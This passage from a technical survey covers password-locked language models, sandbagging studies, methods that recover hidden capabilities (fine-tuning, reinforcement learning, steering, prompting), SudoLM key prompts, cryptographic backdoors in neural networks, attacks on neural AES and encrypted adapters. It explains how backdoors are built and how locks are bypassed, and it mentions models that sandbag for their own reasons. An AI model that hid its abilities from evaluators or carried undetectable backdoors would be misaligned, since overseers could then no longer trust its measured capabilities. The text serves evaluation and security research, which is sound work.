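On tasks that required long answers, training on 512 demonstrations worked little better than training on four. The training software repeated small sets many times, up to 1,024 times for a single demonstration. Even so, a typical run on these tasks took about an hour on one H100, a graphics processor common in AI data centres.

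The quality of the answers mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from Llama-7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below their own level with the password. Adding more Llama-7B answers did not close the gap. On error explanations, the reference answers were good but hard for the model to imitate, so its score stayed below the ceiling. Answers from the strong policy raised the score to the ceiling.

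In two of the four tasks, even a few answers from the weak policy raised the score slightly, although they contained nothing that the locked model wasn't already producing. Greenblatt and colleagues treat the effect as a flaw in their models and show that it is too small to explain the main results.

The lock may have been easy to remove because the researchers added it to a finished model, and fine-tuning tends to make shallow changes that more fine-tuning can undo. They checked this on a toy task in which small networks apply sequences of simple functions to short strings of digits. Some networks learned the task first and the password later, while others had the password in their training data from the start. The networks locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, but the total was still small.

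### Other subjects and other passwords

An attacker may be able to unlock dangerous knowledge without having examples of it. Greenblatt and colleagues tested a version of this by fine-tuning on 512 demonstrations from only part of the locked material. In mathematics, demonstrations from one branch restored the others in full, and demonstrations at one level of difficulty restored the other levels. Transfer between subjects in MMLU was also good, though it varied. When they locked one model on both code and mathematics, demonstrations of either helped to restore the other.

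The transfer between levels of difficulty is especially bad for a lock, because training the model on correct answers to easy problems recovers its ability to solve hard ones. An attacker who can't solve the hardest problems can therefore still unlock the model's ability to solve them.

In another experiment, each domain had its own password, and the model learned to answer poorly when it saw a password for the wrong domain. Training on demonstrations from one domain still unlocked the others about as well as before. The locks were also weaker. When each difficulty level in mathematics had its own password, the model solved about 31% of problems without the right one, probably because it couldn't reliably tell the levels apart. A company that sold virologists one password and security engineers another would therefore have to assume that retraining the model on one group's material could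 also unlock the other group's capabilities.

These tests all used demonstrations from material that the developers had locked, so they don't show that training a model on poetry would unlock virology if poetry had never been locked. An attacker who avoids dangerous examples may still need examples from the locked area, but the mildest ones could be enough.

### When nobody can write a good answer

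An attacker who can't write a good answer may still be able to recognise one, for example by using software to check whether a program passes its tests. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers, the software scores them, and further training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

The simplest variant that Greenblatt and colleagues tried was expert iteration. In each round, they had the locked model answer 640 problems without the password, then fine-tuned it on the 64 best answers. After 50 rounds, this had recovered most of the lost performance in writing code and explaining errors, if the weak policy wasn't too weak. Each reinforcement learning run took about three hours on one GPU.

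Reinforcement learning needs the locked model to produce some good answers to begin with. A model imitating Pythia-1B on competition mathematics almost never solves a problem, so there is little to reward, and the results were much worse. In an extreme case, Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked model to produce random text when the password was missing, and reinforcement learning generally failed. But that model was nearly as easy as the others to unlock with good demonstrations. Random text also makes it obvious that the model is locked, which doesn't matter if the lock is publicly announced but would prevent a developer from deceiving an auditor.

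The experiments thus leave open whether a lock could hold when nobody outside the developer can write good answers to any of the locked problems and the model almost never produces one by chance, since both methods would then have few good answers to train on. Greenblatt and colleagues raise this as a concern about future models whose hidden abilities exceed those of any human demonstrator. The shortage is less of an obstacle to unlocking today's dangerous knowledge, because much of that knowledge builds on a literature with correct answers at every level of difficulty.

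### Why so little training is enough

If a model solves a few per cent of a competition mathematics test before fine-tuning on a single worked solution and nearly half afterwards, it must already have had the skill, because one solution is too little to teach it. Fine-tuning only had to change which of two learned behaviours the model uses when the password is absent.

In a post about the paper, Roger and Greenblatt suggest that multiple choice probably needs so many more examples than tasks with worked solutions because each demonstration contains less information. The right choice among four options gives at most two bits, and a model can memorise it without changing how it answers anything else. A worked solution has hundreds of words, each more likely under the strong policy than under the weak one.

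They also think that their models may be unusually easy to unlock. The locked models were trained on real examples of good answers, so good answers were a prominent alternative that the models didn't have to work out. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team hid abilities in models and another tried to detect them. The study reports some success with training-based elicitation on locked versions of the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3, but likewise warns that models which sandbag for reasons of their own may be harder to elicit. This warning matters for anyone trying to catch a scheming model. It should not reassure a developer who wants a lock, because people with the password need good answers to be readily available, and that may also make the lock easier to remove.

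### Larger models and a look inside the lock

The 2024 experiments used models with about seven billion weights, which is small by current standards. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, repeated the test on eleven models from several developers, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. They trained each model to answer grade-school science questions correctly only when it saw a password. Fine-tuning then recovered between 90% and 103% of the gap between accuracy with and without the password. A figure above 100% means the retrained model did slightly better than the model with the password. The 32-billion-weight model was no harder to unlock than the small ones.

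To learn how the lock works, Le and colleagues also compared a model's activations with and without the password. They found that a few directions in the activations accounted for most of the difference. In one small model, the value along one such direction was −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. As they moved the value from −28 towards +68, accuracy stayed at the locked level for more than half the distance and then jumped. They call the lock a "thresholded gate". It works like the `if` line in the network engineers' program, except that the model learned it in training, and it leaves the skill intact, just as the `if` line left the `takeover` subroutine intact.

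Le and colleagues recovered 94% to 101% of the gap by setting these values directly while the model ran, without changing any weights. But they took the values from runs in which the model had received the password, so an attacker would need the password to do the same. When they used reference values that didn't depend on the password, they recovered only about 28% of the gap on hazardous knowledge. Fine-tuning needs correct answers but not the password, so it remains the stronger method for someone who has only the weights.

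The directions depended very little on the subject. Settings that Le and colleagues derived from school science also restored hidden answers on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction. They conclude that the direction encodes whether the model is withholding an answer, whatever the answer is about. This may also help explain why retraining on one locked subject unlocked others in the earlier experiments.

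### Circuit breaking

An ordinary password lock changes what a model writes but can leave most of its internal processing unchanged. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) tried to build a tougher lock by adding circuit breaking, which trains the model's internal activations directly. When the password is missing, the activations have to differ from those that would lead to a good answer. The aim was again to test evaluators' methods, this time on a harder target.

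Hofstätter and colleagues tested three kinds of methods on WMDP and on APPS, a collection of programming problems. The first was prompting, which included worked examples and prefilling, in which the evaluator writes the first words of the model's answer. The second was activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's activations as it runs. The third was fine-tuning.

On the multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability of both the ordinary password-locked models and the circuit-broken ones. Circuit breaking made recovery somewhat harder, but combinations of techniques still worked well. Steering failed. Recovery was much harder on programming, where only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken models. This could be fine-tuning on the task itself or training against refusals. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend that evaluators fine-tune whenever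 they can.

The prompting result weakens the case for trained passwords even when the model runs on a provider's server. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that worked examples didn't recover the hidden ability, but Hofstätter and colleagues found prompts that did. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) used a password-locked model and a circuit-broken one, and also found that prefilling recovered part of the hidden ability without training. How well a trained password resists prompts thus depends on the task and on how the developer trained it.

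Le and colleagues later reassessed steering, using their own version of the method. It recovered 94% and 99% of the gap on multiple-choice questions in two of the locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, and 44% in a third. Again, these figures depend on having seen the model run with its password.

They also built their own circuit-broken model, which resisted every method they tried. Their activation edit slightly lowered its performance, and even fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the gap. This conflicts with *The Elicitation Game*, where fine-tuning succeeded. The two teams trained their models separately, so differences in the locks or the fine-tuning could explain the conflict. One negative result also doesn't show that more or better fine-tuning would fail.

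The ability was still in the weights. With the password, the circuit-broken model scored within four percentage points of the original. Le and colleagues had applied circuit breaking through a small set of added weights, and switching these off restored the ordinary password lock. They also point out that stronger attacks, which compute a new intervention for each input, have defeated the circuit breakers that developers use against jailbreaks.

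When they applied the activation edit to a circuit-broken model from *The Elicitation Game*, it recovered 89% of the gap as measured by which multiple-choice option the model favoured. When the model had to write freely, the edit recovered only 35%, and much of the text was incoherent. A model that can pick the right answer from a list may still be of little use to someone who needs a working program or a complete protocol. Multiple-choice tests can therefore make a lock look weaker than it is, and the programming results are the better guide to whether an attacker gets usable help.

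### SudoLM

Some researchers intend the key for real users. *Locket* (2025), by He, Duddu and Asokan, cites a 2024 paper in which Tang, Chuang and colleagues proposed a "key prompt" for protecting language models. Later in 2024, *SudoLM*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues, described a system for controlling access to chosen parts of a model's knowledge. The name comes from the Unix command `sudo`, which gives a user an administrator's powers. Their example is a question about prescription drugs that a cautious model declines to answer even when a doctor asks it.

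Liu and colleagues considered two simpler designs. Separate models for experts and for the public would each need training and maintenance. A filter outside the model could block restricted answers, but a model with no information about who is asking may mix restricted and public knowledge in every draft, so the filter would often have to block the whole answer. A model that recognises a key can include or withhold restricted knowledge question by question.

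The key is a string of ten tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Liu and colleagues pick the tokens at random and put the string in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a user's message. For a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{45}$ such strings, so trying them all is infeasible.

They train the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to the same prompt. For a restricted question with the key, the preferred response is a detailed answer and the rejected one is a refusal. Without the key, the two change places. For ordinary questions, the helpful answer always wins. Let $\lambda$ be the key, $x$ the question, $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. For any response $y$, define

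$$r(y) = \log \frac{P_\theta(y \mid \lambda, x)}{P_0(y \mid \lambda, x)},$$

where $P_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives the response and $P_0$ is the same probability in a frozen copy from before this training. The loss for a restricted question with the key is then

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\,r(y_w) - r(y_l)\,]\bigr).$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the copy. The loss falls when training raises the probability of the preferred response more than that of the rejected one.

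Liu and colleagues tested the method on three Llama models. In one experiment, they restricted all medical questions, using about 7,320 exchanges between patients and doctors. GPT-4 scored the Llama 3 version's medical answers at 92.5 out of 100 with the key, compared with 91.8 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The model's MMLU score fell from 65.2 to 63.9, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 64.3. By these measures, the lock does not worsen medical answers for users with the key, and it has very little effect on performance for other users. The model answered or refused as intended in 99.8% of cases.

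In the other experiment, Liu and colleagues restricted facts about particular people. They used TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors, and restricted the 400 questions about 20 of them. Llama 3 made the right decision in 94.75% of cases. A model that answers every question would score 90.91%, because only one query in eleven should be refused, so this score can't be compared directly with the similar one from the medical experiment. The reported precision and recall imply that Llama 3 gave a detailed answer to about 43 of the 400 restricted questions without the key, or 11%. The rate was about 17% for the smaller Llama 2 model and about 1% for the larger one.

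Liu and colleagues tested whether users could guess the key by giving each model thirty random wrong keys, ten each of 5, 10 and 20 tokens. The models refused every restricted question, and the researchers infer that only an exact match unlocks them. Thirty random strings can't establish that, because almost none of them would resemble the key. The 2024 experiment found a response to phrases close to the password, so a test would have to include strings that differ from the key by a token or two. The perfect refusal rate is also hard to reconcile with the 11% of restricted questions that the model answered with no key at all.

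They tested robustness with wrong keys but not with retraining. TOFU would suit a retraining test well. The authors it describes are fictitious, so a model can't have learned about them anywhere else, and an attacker can't look up the answers. If retraining on the public authors made the model reveal information about the restricted ones, that information could only have come from the locked weights.

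Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the key is fixed and that a single key separates only two levels of access. A leaked key is therefore a serious problem. On a server, the provider can cancel a leaked password in seconds, but replacing a trained one requires new training. If the weights have been published, replacing the key doesn't help, because the old copies still accept the old one.

### A gate stored in the weights

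A trained password is a gate, since the ability behind it remains in the weights. Unlike a gate in the network program, it can't be seen and removed by hand by someone who holds the weights, but they can remove it by fine-tuning the model, without having to find it.

The locked ability also remains in the model and is easy to recover. Unlocking the mathematics model often took one good solution and about an hour on one processor. One solution wouldn't bring a model that had never learned competition mathematics close to 45% on MATH. A longer password wouldn't prevent the attack, because the attack doesn't use the password.

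A customer who can fine-tune the model is nearly as dangerous as someone who has its weights. The provider can inspect the customer's training data, but correct answers to easy, harmless-looking questions from the locked area may be enough to unlock the ability, and a filter for dangerous content is unlikely to reject such data. The provider would therefore have to test each customer's fine-tuned copy for the locked ability.

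A trained password can work against someone who can only send prompts, and Greenblatt and colleagues' models resisted most of the prompting they tried. But the prompting results in *The Elicitation Game* show that it sometimes fails, and Le and colleagues, citing *Locket*, describe earlier locks as weak against prompts. A provider whose users can only send prompts could instead check the key on its server. The advantage of a trained password is that one model can judge each question in context and still answer the harmless ones. A provider can combine the two methods by having the server check the key and then insert the trained password, so that users never see it.

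## Cryptographic checks built into a neural network

A developer can write a password check into a neural network by hand, choosing weights that carry out a cryptographic calculation, instead of training the model to recognise the password. A trained model may respond to a phrase that is nearly right, but a hand-written check can reject a key with a single wrong bit. Cryptographers can also prove how hard the check is to pass without the key.

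A neural network can run a cryptographic check because its neurons can act as logic gates. A typical neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$, which replaces a negative sum with zero. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are bits, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise, so this neuron computes "and". The expression $1 - x$ computes "not". Every digital calculation on a fixed number of bits can be built from these gates, so a large enough network can perform it.

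### Signed requests

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses digital signatures to control a network's behaviour. In a signature scheme, someone with the secret signing key can sign any message, and anyone with the public verification key can check the signature. Nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message without the signing key.

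The paper presents the construction as an attack. A bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications, and the company adds a circuit that verifies signatures and runs beside the classifier. The circuit treats each application as some data $w$, a bit $y$ and a possible signature $\sigma$. If $h$ is the honest classifier and $vk$ the verification key, the bank receives

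$$\tilde h(w, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } \mathrm{Verify}(vk, (w, y), \sigma) = \text{accept},\\ h(w, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With a valid signature, the answer depends only on $y$, so the company can sell approvals. Every other application gets the honest classifier's answer.

The same design can serve as a lock. Let $A$ and $B$ be the two versions of a model from the earlier example, of which only $A$ has learned advanced virology. For a request $m$ with signature $\sigma$, the locked model computes

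$$M(m, \sigma) = \begin{cases} A(m) & \text{if } \mathrm{Verify}(vk, m, \sigma) = \text{accept},\\ B(m) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The developer signs the requests of approved users, and everyone else gets answers from $B$.

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simpler check that shows why they need signatures. They divide the input into $n$ groups of bits (for example, 2,048 groups) and choose a secret string of $n$ bits. The check passes if, for every group, the number of ones is odd where the secret bit is 1 and even where it is 0. An input passes by chance with probability $2^{-n}$, but the secret string is part of the network, so someone can learn it by examining the network or by collecting enough valid inputs.

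A password can be stolen even when the program stores only its hash, because the user has to type the password into the request, and anyone who sees that request can copy the password into another one. A signature is valid only for the message it was computed from, so it fails when attached to a different question. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability and prove that it holds even against an observer who can request activated versions of many inputs of their choice. In a lock, an observer could still repeat a signed request word for word, but this would only ask the model the same question again.

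Signatures also let the developer keep the signing key. A laboratory could run the model on its own machines and send each sensitive request to the developer, who would vet it and return a signature. A thief who stole one signed request would get only the answer to that request, not the whole capability that a stolen password would unlock. But the laboratory would need a connection to the developer and would have to reveal its sensitive requests, losing some of the privacy that makes a local model attractive.

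Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, tested a signature check as a lock on image classifiers. The user submits a signing key and a batch of images. The software uses the key to sign a message made from the first image, and the verifier checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the user receives the classifier's answers. Otherwise, the software swaps the top label's score with that of another label, which it picks with a hash.

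| Image collection | Categories | Accuracy with a valid key | Accuracy without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 92.26% | 9.91% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 80.11% | 0.09% |

Users with a valid key get the full accuracy of the unlocked classifier, while users without one do about as well as guessing. But this version loses the main advantage of signatures, because submitting the signing key itself exposes it, as with a password. The classifier also computes its real answer before the software corrupts it, so anyone with the weights can read that answer directly. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that their applications strictly require black-box access, meaning users can submit inputs but can't look inside the model.

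### What the signature proof covers

The security proof for the signature construction assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Under that assumption, no efficient procedure without the signing key can find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original differ. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this even for a searcher with a complete description of the network, including the verification key.

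This means that someone who has the model's weights can't find a prompt that opens the lock. Rephrasing, worked examples and automated search fail because they would have to produce a valid signature. Passwords that a model is trained to recognize have no comparable guarantee, and prompting has bypassed some of them.

The proof covers only the search for inputs that pass the check. Someone who holds the weights can also change the network itself, so the proof doesn't show that the capability behind the check is inert. In the paper's first construction, the network ends in a selector that outputs one of two answers depending on a single value, which is 1 if the check has passed and 0 if it has not. A weight-holder can fix that value at 1 and bypass the check, however strong the signature scheme is.

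Goldwasser and colleagues note that someone given the model may be able to tell that it has a backdoor. The behaviour their backdoor triggers is also just a choice between approving and rejecting a loan, which, unlike knowledge of virology, isn't worth stealing.

### Persistence to gradient descent

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that retraining can leave a hand-built circuit untouched. Fine-tuning normally uses gradient descent. The software measures how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, a number that is large when the model's answers are bad, and then moves the weights in the direction that reduces it:

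$$\mathbf{w} \leftarrow \mathbf{w} - \eta\, \nabla \ell(\mathbf{w}).$$

Here $\mathbf{w}$ is the list of weights, $\ell$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the step size. The gradient $\nabla \ell(\mathbf{w})$ lists the effect of each weight on the loss. If every entry is zero, the weights don't change, however many steps the software takes.

In most natural versions of the signature circuit, the last neuron receives a negative sum and outputs zero when the input has no valid signature. Slightly changing a weight inside the circuit leaves the sum negative and the output at zero, so the gradient for that weight is zero. Someone without the signing key can't produce a signed training example, so their fine-tuning never changes the circuit.

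The general theorem goes further. For any network $N$, there is a network $N'$ that gives the same output on every input and has a zero gradient for every loss. $N'$ has one extra layer and is larger than $N$ by a constant factor. The construction places three copies of $N$ side by side and takes a majority vote. If the copies output $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, each either 0 or 1, the final neuron outputs 1 when

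$$v_1 + v_2 + v_3 \ge \tfrac{3}{2}.$$

Changing one weight inside the first copy can at worst reverse $v_1$, and the majority vote stays the same because the other two copies are unaffected. Small changes to the final neuron also have no effect, because the sum is 0 or 3 and any threshold between those values separates them. No small change to a single weight affects the output, so every entry of the gradient is zero.

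A zero gradient describes only the effect of tiny weight changes. If someone raises the threshold from 1.5 to 4, $N'$ outputs 0 on every input, even though the gradient for the threshold was zero. Changing two copies together can also reverse the vote. Someone with the weights can also keep one copy and discard the other two and the vote to recover $N$, then train it as usual. A person who understands the structure can make these edits by hand, even though gradient descent can't find them.

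Ngo and colleagues rely on a similar kind of persistence for their signature-based watermark. They prove that the watermark survives any change to the classifier's weights, but the proof assumes the verifier stays fixed, and someone who has the weights has no reason to leave the verifier unchanged.

If the theorem were applied to a whole model, approved users couldn't fine-tune the model for their own work either. But the three-copy proof doesn't carry over directly to language models, because it requires copies that output exactly 0 or 1, and a language model outputs a real-valued score for every possible next token.

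### A secret that takes three queries to find

A second gap in the signature proof is that it treats inputs as strings of bits. Neural networks compute with real numbers, so the arithmetic allows an attacker to enter 0.3 or −7 where the designer expected a bit. In *Deep Neural Cryptography* (2026), Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues studied how such inputs affect cryptography.

One of them, the cryptographer Adi Shamir, gives a small example. Shamir, in the slides of a talk also called *Deep Neural Cryptography*, considers a neuron that recognises the three-bit secret 101:

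$$f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - 1).$$

For the input 101, the sum is $1 - 0 + 1 - 1 = 1$. For the other seven bit strings, it is zero or negative, so the neuron outputs 0. The neuron is therefore a point function as long as its inputs are bits. Shamir calls it a corner function because the eight strings are the corners of a cube and the output is positive at only one of them.

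An attacker who can enter only bits has to try the corners one at a time. An attacker who can enter real numbers can start from the centre of the cube, $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, and move a distance of 3 along each axis in turn:

| Input | $x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - 1$ | Output | Secret bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| (0.5, 3.5, 0.5) | −3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 3.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |

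Three queries reveal a whole three-bit secret, and the method works for any length. For an $n$-bit secret with $k$ ones, the neuron adds the inputs where the secret has a 1, subtracts the others, and subtracts $k - 1$. At the centre, where every input is 1/2, the sum is $1 - n/2$ whatever the secret is. Increasing one input by $n$ from there raises the sum to $1 + n/2$ if that bit is 1 and lowers it further if the bit is 0, so each query reveals one bit. A 128-bit secret takes 128 queries with real-valued inputs, compared with about $2^{128}$ with binary inputs.

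An attacker limited to binary inputs learns almost nothing from each failed guess, because the neuron outputs 0 for every wrong input. With non-binary inputs, the output depends on each secret bit separately, so the attacker can find the bits one by one. Someone who has the weights doesn't need queries, because the signs of the three weights (plus, minus, plus) reveal the secret, 101.

### AES as a neural network

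Gerault and colleagues applied the same idea to AES, the most widely used cipher. A network that could run AES might decrypt a request or check that an input is authorised. Attempts to train networks to compute AES have failed, so the researchers built theirs by hand from corner functions.

AES repeatedly combines data with key bits and passes the result through a fixed table, the S-box, which turns eight bits into eight others. Each output bit of the table is 1 for exactly 128 of the 256 possible inputs. A network can compute that bit by adding 128 corner functions, so the whole table takes 1,024 neurons. To combine a data bit $x$ with a key bit $k$, AES uses XOR, which is 1 when the two differ:

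$$\mathrm{XOR}(x, k) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - k) + \mathrm{ReLU}(k - x).$$

When the inputs are bits, the finished network agrees exactly with AES. For other numbers, the formula equals the distance between $x$ and $k$, so comparing the outputs for the inputs 0.1 and −0.1 reveals one bit of the key. If $k = 0$, both inputs are the same distance from $k$, and the rest of the network receives the same value for both. If $k = 1$, the distances are 0.9 and 1.1, and the ciphertexts usually differ.

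The attack takes time proportional to the length of the key, and it succeeded in all the researchers' tests on full AES-128. In the sample results published with the code for *Deep Neural Cryptography* (2026), the attack recovers all 128 bits of a random key from 512 pairs of inputs. Limiting inputs to values between 0 and 1 raises the number of pairs to 4,096 but doesn't stop the attack. The International Association for Cryptologic Research, which runs the Eurocrypt conference where the paper appeared, has given the code its "Results Reproduced" badge.

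A longer key may not help much. *Assessing Geometric Security of AES Neural Realizations* (Kwangjo Kim, 2026) reports recovering the complete key from similar networks for all three AES key lengths, with no failures over 1,000 random keys. A later preprint, *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography* (Kim and Lee, 2026), disputes this, saying that the known attacks recover only the key used in the first round, which is the whole key in AES-128 but only half of it in AES-256. The preprint's own attack needs about $2^{39}$ queries to recover the other half, which is still far less work than guessing 128 unknown bits.

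### Repairing the network

A network of ReLU neurons can't fully fix this problem by rounding every input to 0 or 1 before the cipher begins, because its output changes continuously with its input. As an input moves from 0 to 1, the rounded value must pass through every value in between, so some inputs still reach the cipher as fractions.

Gerault and colleagues accept that some fractions will get through and make sure that they produce no useful output. The first part of their repair is a steeper rounding function,

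$$\mathrm{STEP}(x) = 3\,\bigl[\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac{1}{3}) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac{2}{3})\bigr],$$

which is exactly 0 below one third and exactly 1 above two thirds. Only inputs between those values reach the cipher as fractions, and Shamir calls this region the "danger zone".

The second part is a mask, a function that the network computes from its inputs alone. The mask is 0 when every input is a bit, so it doesn't affect ordinary use. When any input lies in the danger zone, the mask is at least 1 and forces all the outputs to 0. Between these two cases, the outputs fade gradually.

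The security proof follows from this design. In the danger zone, the attacker sees only zeros. Everywhere else, the rounding turns the inputs into a string of bits, so the output is AES's normal output for that string, scaled down by a mask that the attacker can calculate without the key. The attacker therefore learns nothing from a real-valued query that they couldn't learn from a binary one.

The repair adds a constant number of layers and a number of neurons proportional to the number of inputs and outputs. In the benchmarks published with the code, the repair slowed the AES network by 2.8% on a single 128-bit block and by 0.3% on 10,000 blocks. The protected cipher took about 6 milliseconds for 2,048 tokens of text. GPT-2 Large took 30 milliseconds on the same amount of text and Llama 3.1 8B took 1.79 seconds, so the cipher's share of the running time is noticeable for a small model and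 negligible for a larger one.

The proof assumes exact real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision. Kim and Lee found an input value that the rounding step fails to turn into a bit because of this limited precision. They used it to recover the key of the protected AES-128 network in 128 queries. The attack worked in all four number formats they tried, including the most precise. Limiting inputs to the range from 0 to 1 before the rounding step blocks this attack, but it is still an open question whether the whole construction can be proved secure in limited precision.

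### When the attacker can skip the tokens

The relevance of real-valued inputs to a language model is not obvious, because its users type text. The software splits the text into tokens and looks up a list of numbers for each token in a table. The rest of the network works only with those numbers, so a user who sends text can give it only combinations of lists from the table.

Someone who has the model's weights can bypass the embedding table and feed any numbers into the network. A check that rejects every possible text might still accept numbers that correspond to no text, so a proof about strings of bits isn't enough. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest handling real-valued inputs by reading each number's sign as a bit. This works with neurons that switch abruptly from 0 to 1, but a ReLU network can only approximate that switch.

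For signatures, the repair closes this gap, at least in exact arithmetic. Shamir explains that anyone who could find a real-valued signature that the repaired network accepts could also forge a valid binary one. The guarantee therefore covers any numbers that someone with the weights might enter as the network's input.

The AES network has no such protection against someone who holds its weights, because it contains a secret. In a later version of Shamir's talk, the key is a set of internal weights that the adversary can neither see nor change, but someone who holds the weights can do both.

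Someone who has the model's weights can also bypass the check, either by inserting values after the rounding and masking layers or by setting the check's result directly. The repair makes the check harder to fool but doesn't prevent these bypasses. A digital locker is less exposed to them because its contents stay encrypted without the key.

### Keyed behaviour that a weight-holder can't detect

Some theoretical work aims at a stronger property called white-box undetectability, which means that no efficient test can distinguish a model with the keyed behaviour from an ordinary one, even with access to all the weights. Researchers study this mainly as a threat to people who use models trained by others, but it is also relevant to inertness.

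Suppose someone with a locked model's weights could efficiently extract its hidden skill, using a method that fails on models without the skill. They could then tell which kind of model they had by applying the method and testing the result. So if no efficient test can distinguish the two kinds, no such method can exist, and the hidden skill would be unusable without the trigger.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove white-box undetectability only for simple networks with one hidden layer and a random first layer. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to any network that its developer obfuscates before release. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) proves a version that holds even against a tester with unlimited computing power.

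| Result | Networks covered | What the key does | Can someone who sees it used once reuse it? | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | One hidden layer, random first layer | Reverses a classifier's answer | Yes | Certain lattice problems are hard (for the main version) |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network, obfuscated before release | Sets a classifier's answer | No | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
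| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks that meet three conditions | Finds different inputs with almost the same output | Yes | None for undetectability; standard cryptographic assumptions for the key's advantage |

Undetectability alone doesn't make a key valuable. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that in the random-features construction with lattice problems, someone without the key can efficiently do better than the key's owner. They credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, who are among the researchers Aaronson mentions as objecting to the 2022 paper. Everyone already had access to the behaviour, so hiding the key didn't restrict it.

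In the construction by Bogdanov and colleagues, the network's first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses $n$ numbers into $m$. The later layers can neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs are whole numbers from a limited range. The key is a list of numbers $\mathbf{z}$ that can be added to any input $\mathbf{x}$ with almost no change in the network's output. An efficient attacker who has all the weights but not $\mathbf{z}$ can't find any two different inputs whose outputs are nearly as close. The key owner's advantage over the attacker grows exponentially with the compression ratio $n/m$.

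This may help prove who trained a model. The owner reveals $\mathbf{z}$, and anyone can check it by running the model on two inputs. But it can't lock up a skill such as virology, because under the proof, the weights of keyed and ordinary models follow almost the same probability distribution. If nearly every keyed model contained hidden virology knowledge, nearly every ordinary model trained the same way would have to as well. That is plausible for coincidences between inputs, which exist in all such networks but are hard to find, and implausible for knowledge that only the keyed models were taught.

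The result by Kalavasis and colleagues comes closest to a lock. Their construction is undetectable to someone with the weights, and seeing it used doesn't help an observer use it again. The theorem concerns classifiers, but the argument about inertness should also apply to a larger capability if the ordinary model used for comparison is the same size. For language models, they also assume that a suitable function for concealing information in text exists.

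All of this depends on indistinguishability obfuscation. The comparison is between two obfuscated models, so the theorem doesn't cover a model that its developer releases in the usual, unobfuscated form. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as "purely theoretical" and leave practical versions to future work.

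## Unlearning and capabilities stored in separate parts

To build a digital locker for a language model, a developer would have to put the dangerous capability in a separate part of the weights, encrypt that part and publish the rest. Ordinary encryption is enough for this. Separating the capability is the hard part, since encryption can't protect any of it left in the published weights.

### An encrypted adapter

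An adapter is a small set of weights added to a finished model to change what it can do. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves an existing table of weights $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner tables:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, together they hold 131,072, less than 1% as many. Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$, so the developer can store a new skill as a small file and remove the skill by not loading the file.

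Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained an 800-million-weight model with four removable modules of 49.2 million weights each, one of them for virology. They did not encrypt the modules, but a developer easily could. At two bytes per weight, the release would consist of:

- the general weights, about 1.6 GB, which anyone can read and run
- the virology module, about 98 MB, in encrypted form
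- a digital locker containing the key to the encrypted module

People without the password get the general model. A virologist with the password opens the locker, decrypts the module and loads it next to the general weights. Each layer then adds the module's output to its own, so the model can use what the module learned.

From then on, the virologist has a readable 98 MB file and can copy it. Anyone who receives a copy can add it to the public weights without a password, and the developer can't withdraw it. Giving each user a different password wouldn't reveal who leaked the module, because every password decrypts the same file. Hardware that decrypts the module inside a protected part of the chip would make copying harder, but the lock would then depend on that hardware.

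An attacker without the password can either try to open the encrypted file or try to teach virology to the public weights. A random 128-bit key rules out the first, so whether the capability is inert depends only on the public weights. If they never learned virology, the scheme meets the definition exactly, because they are its comparison model $M_0$. If they learned virology and the developer then tried to erase it, the lock's security depends on how well the erasure worked.

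### Hiding a fact and removing it

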